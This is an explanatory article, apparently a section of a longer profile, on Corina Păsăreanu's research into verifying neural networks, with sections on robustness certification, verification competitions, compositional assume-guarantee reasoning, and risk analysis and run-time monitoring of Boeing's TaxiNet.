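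The last objection was that the checks took too long. In 2021 the best tools could need five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on a small image network. The paper therefore recommended training networks to be easy to certify, by limiting how fast their scores can change. If the top label leads by 2 points and a one-unit change in the input can reduce that lead by at most 10, then no change smaller than 2/10, or 0.2 units, can alter the answer. This check takes almost no time, but standard transformers, the networks behind large language models, have no such limit on how fast their scores can change.

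The paper also argued that accuracy and provable robustness need not conflict, because in theory a network can always have both if the classes are far enough apart, but training has not yet produced such a network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for networks trained for provable robustness in classifying small photographs. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the full range in every colour value, was right on 83.5% of test images, and a verifier certified 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, was right on 57.2%, and the verifier certified 35.5%.

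A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that issues it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three flaws in a certifier that Klas Leino, one of Păsăreanu's co-authors on the 2023 paper, had published with others. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding. One of the errors would let an attacker who chose a network's initial weights obtain certificates for inputs where the network was not robust.

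### The size of network that tools can verify

The verification competition shows how much the tools have improved since DeepSafe. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won both years.

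For a given region of inputs, this tool calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take, which avoids going through the activation patterns one by one. Many neurons are always on or always off in that region, so they need no further analysis. If the final bounds are too loose for a proof, the tool splits the problem, for example by assuming that an undecided neuron is on and then that it is off.

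In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%. It found counterexamples for 1,182 of these and proofs for the rest. The time limit for each ACAS Xu problem was 116 seconds, while the DeepSafe team had allowed 12 hours for each region.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set in training. Another network had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which leaves a much smaller space to search, so size can be a misleading guide to difficulty. Transformers are still difficult to verify. One set of problems used transformers that classify images, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models often have hundreds of billions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, had simplified these transformers to make verification easier.

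The verifiers also produce errors. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They listed none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code.

### Explaining what a network computes

Păsăreanu's recent work on networks has focused more on explaining them. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) extended the tool so that its rules can refer to the values of neurons as well as whether they are on or off. They list uses for the rules, including repairing networks and monitoring them in operation, and they applied the tool to vision-language models, which process both images and text. When proving the rules is infeasible for a large model, they can still be tested on data, but testing does not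 guarantee that they hold.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network has learned, but they had no agreed test of whether their explanations were correct. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, proposes a set of axioms for such a test, based on the idea of abstraction from program analysis. She and her colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

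Under these axioms, an explanation is a simple program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. Each step must produce the same result as its part of the network, both on its own and when the steps run in sequence. Replacing a part of the network with the matching step must not change the final answer. The axioms allow a small rate of error, so researchers can test them on sample inputs instead of proving them for every input.

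The team trained a transformer on 2-SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁". The network had to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all the clauses. Each puzzle had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the training set contained 1.2 million puzzles. The transformer had two layers and a few hundred thousand parameters.

The researchers found that the network first groups the symbols into clauses and then tests the formula against different combinations of true and false values. They checked this explanation against the axioms on separate puzzles, and it passed. Five variables have only 32 combinations, so a small network can try them all, and the researchers could look for several known 2-SAT algorithms. A large language model has perhaps a million times as many parameters, and for most of what it does, such as answering a medical question,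 nobody has a short algorithm to compare it with.

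## Verifying a system one component at a time

A proof about a neural network does not show that the aircraft using it is safe, because the rest of the aircraft may tolerate a wrong output or turn a small error into an accident. To verify whole systems, Păsăreanu built on the modular reasoning in her thesis.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose a system has two components, M₁ and M₂, and must satisfy a property P. An assumption A describes how the surroundings of M₁ behave. The assume-guarantee rule has two premises:

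1. M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

If both are true, M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. Păsăreanu's lecture slides, *Automated Compositional Verification*, credit this style of reasoning to several researchers of the early 1980s. One example she gives of an assumption is that a spacecraft starts docking only after it has jettisoned its launch abort system.

The rule can save a lot of memory. If each component has 1,000 states, the two together can have a million. If the assumption A has only ten states, checking each premise involves at most about 10,000 states.

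The hard part is finding an assumption A that is strict enough for M₁ to satisfy P but loose enough for M₂ to satisfy A. Engineers used to write assumptions by hand. In 2002 Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer showed how to compute the weakest assumption, which allows every environment in which M₁ satisfies P and no others, but the computation can produce exponentially many states.

### Learning the assumption

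In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu avoided that computation by learning the assumption step by step. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the sequences in some unknown set, by asking questions about the set. Here the sequences consist of actions at the boundary between M₁ and its surroundings, and the set contains those under which M₁ cannot break P. A model checker answers the questions:

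1. The learner asks about individual sequences. The model checker runs M₁ with each one and answers yes if M₁ cannot break P.
2. The learner builds a candidate A from the answers.
3. The model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies P under A. If it does not, the counterexample contains a sequence that A should have excluded, and the learner uses it to build a new candidate.
4. If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, both premises are true and P is proved.
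5. If M₂ fails, it can produce a sequence that A excludes. The model checker runs M₁ with that sequence. If M₁ breaks P, the system has a real error. Otherwise A was too strict, and the learner builds a new candidate that allows the sequence.

Each candidate has more states than the one before, and none has more than the weakest assumption, so the process always ends. It often ends early, because a smaller assumption can be enough for the proof.

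The example in the slides has two components, Input and Output. Input repeats the actions *in*, *send* and *ack* (acknowledge), and Output repeats *send*, *out* and *ack*. They perform *send* and *ack* together. The property requires *in* and *out* to alternate, starting with *in*. Input is M₁, so the assumption concerns *send*, *out* and *ack*.

The learner first finds that *out* by itself can break the property, because it may happen before any *in*. Its first candidate therefore forbids *out* and allows *send* and *ack* in any order. Under this candidate Input can perform *in*, *send*, *ack*, *in*, which has two *in*s with no *out* between them. The learner now knows that it must exclude *send* followed directly by *ack*, and its next candidate has two states:

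| State | *send* | *out* | *ack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | go to 1 | forbidden | stay in 0 |
| 1 | go to 0 | go to 0 | forbidden |

Input now has to wait for an *out* between *send* and *ack*, so it satisfies the property. Output always performs *send*, *out*, *ack*, which the table allows. Both premises are true, so the model checker has proved the property without building the combined system.

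### The Mars rover arbiter and the objection to splitting

In *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou used SPIN, an established model checker for software designs, to apply the method to a design from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. Several parts of a rover, such as its instruments and radio, request shared resources, and a component called the arbiter grants or denies the requests. The arbiter must prevent incompatible activities, such as driving while taking a picture.

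They split off one user of the resources at a time. They learned an assumption for the first user, treated it as the property the remaining users and the arbiter had to satisfy, and repeated the process. According to Păsăreanu's slides, the method handled more than five users, whereas checking the whole system at once ran out of memory.

The method used less memory but took more time, partly because the program had to start SPIN separately for every question. The authors noted that earlier experiments had saved less memory on Java code than on designs, because code contains much more detail.

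Cobleigh later helped make the strongest case against the method. With George Avrunin and Lori Clarke, one of the inventors of symbolic execution, he tried every way of splitting a set of example systems in two. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, they reported that splitting rarely let them verify a larger system than ordinary model checking could, and that even then the gain was small. Păsăreanu accepted part of this in her slides, writing that the method can take much longer and is not always better than checking the whole system, though it sometimes needs far less memory.

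One response was alphabet refinement, a method for making the assumptions smaller that Mihaela Gheorghiu, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu published in 2007. It starts with only a few of the actions at the boundary and adds others when needed. In the Input and Output example, it can start with *out* alone. The assumption then has to forbid every *out*, because it cannot depend on whether a *send* came first. Output breaks this assumption by performing *send* and then *out*. When the model checker runs Input with the full sequence, it finds no violation, so the failure is a false alarm. The tool then adds *send* to the assumption's actions and starts again.

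Păsăreanu reported that this improved the method significantly, but it does not solve the problem of choosing a good split. Her slides compare learning with a 2008 alternative, which builds A as an abstraction of M₂ so that the second premise is automatically true. The alternative used less memory than learning in 12 of 14 cases without alphabet refinement, but in only 7 of 15 when both methods used refinement. She attributed the weaker results to uneven splits, where one component was much larger than the other.

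### TaxiNet with measured error rates

Besides saving memory, splitting helps with systems that contain neural networks, because engineers can model an aircraft's controller but not every image its camera might take. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed giving each component a contract that describes its inputs and outputs. A designer could then reason about the system using the network's contract instead of the network. The proposal left open how to connect such a contract to the safety of the whole system.

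Two studies in 2023 addressed this problem using TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. Boeing supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

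In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates. They divided the taxiway into five zones and the aircraft's angle into three ranges, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. In 7,035 of these, the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. The network classified 4,748 of those correctly (67.5%), but classified 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. In the model, an aircraft pointing straight therefore appears to point left 30.4% of the time, and the controller may steer it to the right by mistake.

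A probabilistic model checker combined these rates with models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. The paper plots the results over time, and the model in its appendix is enough to work out the first few moves by hand. An aircraft starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead takes at least three moves to leave the taxiway. Nearly all the risk is on the right. The aircraft has a 26.6% chance of first steering right, then a 19.9% chance of continuing outwards, then a 17.2% chance of doing so again and leaving the taxiway. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.9% that all three happen.

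The team also added a run-time monitor, which operates alongside the network and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Its rules came from Prophecy, the tool that finds patterns in a network's neurons. The monitor accepted 82.1% of the images, and the network's accuracy for the angle on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the monitor. When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops the aircraft. With the monitor, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves falls to about 0.4%.

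These figures depend on the images being representative of real operation. The paper explicitly assumes independent samples from conditions that do not change. If Boeing's images show less rain or glare than occurs at a real airport, the calculated risk may be too low.

In the model, each image also passes or fails the check independently of the others, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. A real aircraft at dusk would take ten similar images, and the monitor might reject them all, so the model probably understates how often the aircraft would stop.

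### TaxiNet with a generated assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues derived their safety condition without images. They treated the controller and the aircraft's movement as M₁, and the camera and network as M₂. They first confirmed that M₁ was safe if the network made no errors. Then they allowed the network to give any answer and used a version of the 2002 method to compute the weakest assumption that kept the aircraft safe.

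The resulting conditions allow errors that do no harm. For example, suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing right. The network may report this correctly, or it may place the aircraft in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight. In all three cases the controller steers left, as it should. Developers can test a network against these conditions, which are less strict than requiring every answer to be correct.

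The assumptions were much smaller than M₁. With three zones and three ranges of angle, M₁ had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 zones, M₁ had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. Computing that larger assumption took 82 seconds.

Nobody could prove the second premise, that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption, so Păsăreanu and her co-authors proposed using the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system when the network's outputs violate it. An aircraft does not have access to its true position, so they generated a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's outputs. This works because, in their model, the starting position and the outputs so far determine exactly where the aircraft is.

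The safety guarantee therefore depends on the model of the aircraft but not on any data. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could move the aircraft somewhere the model does not predict. The monitor can also be too strict to be useful. Using error rates from Boeing's images, the team found that the probability of a violation approached 100% as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

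### Changing light and uncertain positions

In 2025 Păsăreanu and several colleagues returned to the question of whether the data represent the conditions in which a system operates. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), they divided Boeing's TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. The network judged the angle correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the chance of an error over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight.

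| Light in the two stretches | Highest chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. An engineer who saw only that figure would not learn that the system works reasonably well in good light but should not operate in the dark.

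The light may also change in ways that nobody can predict, so the paper gives a rule that covers any order of conditions. The engineer looks for a requirement on the aircraft's position that, if met at the start of any stretch, is still met at the end. If an aircraft that meets the requirement has a probability of error of at most ε in any one stretch, its probability of error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For example, if ε is 1%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The method still needs images for every condition, so it offers no guarantee about fog without images taken in fog.

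Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, represented the network's uncertainty by replacing its single position estimate with a set of possible positions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses labelled examples to determine how large the set must be to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A shield, a run-time monitor that limits a system's actions, then allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

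The team tested this with a simulated robot on a taxiway, using 5,500 images. The shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that used the network's single answer. But requiring a higher probability makes the sets larger, and sometimes the robot gets stuck because no action is safe for every position in the set. At 95% it rarely got stuck and could complete its task more often than with the ordinary shield, but at 99% and 99.5% it got stuck so often that it completed the task less often.

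The proven bound on the risk over a whole journey covers only systems that perceive their position perfectly and never get stuck. If each action may carry a risk of up to 10%, the strictest limit tested, the bound after 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, which is too high to be useful in practice.

They left even the guarantee for a single action under imperfect perception to future work. The 95% figure holds only if the labelled examples come from the same conditions the robot meets in operation, and the shield changes those conditions by changing where the robot goes. They suggested collecting new examples with the shield in place and repeating the process, but had not tested whether this would work.

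### Using AI to check AI

Păsăreanu has also argued for using newer AI models to help with assurance. In *Fighting AI with AI* (2025), Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu proposed two sets of tools, REACT and SemaLens. REACT would use a large language model to turn requirements written in English into precise properties. Because English is ambiguous, the model would offer several interpretations, and the engineer would choose between them by accepting or rejecting example scenarios. Other software would then check the requirements for conflicts and generate tests.

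SemaLens would use models that relate images to text, so that a monitor can check camera images against a requirement. In the paper's example, a NASA rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A model called CLIP measures how closely each image matches descriptions of the path and the cone. The monitor treats a description as true if its score is above 0.4, and checks whether the sequence of results satisfies the requirement.

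The paper presents a research idea and one worked example, but does not measure how often the tools make mistakes. The authors acknowledged that such models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. CLIP is also a neural network, so anyone relying on the monitor would need evidence of its accuracy in the conditions where the rover operates, as with TaxiNet.

Participants in a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation had discussed this difficulty in February 2025. Rajeev Alur organised the workshop, and Păsăreanu led discussions with Greg Durrett, Hadas Kress-Gazit and René Vidal. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), noted that run-time monitors usually do not have access to the true state of the world, which limits what they can check, and that formal verification often cannot handle properties that are hard to express mathematically. The participants called for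 safety to be a central goal in designing learning algorithms. They wanted public funding for this research because companies find it hard to make money from safety.

More recent work by others also favours dividing systems into parts with explicit contracts. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large AI models should assist engineers, and that independent tools should check the models' output wherever correctness can be defined. REACT largely fits this advice, because an engineer and formal tools examine the language model's interpretations. The SemaLens monitor fits it less well, because no independent tool checks CLIP's output on whether the rover is still on the path.
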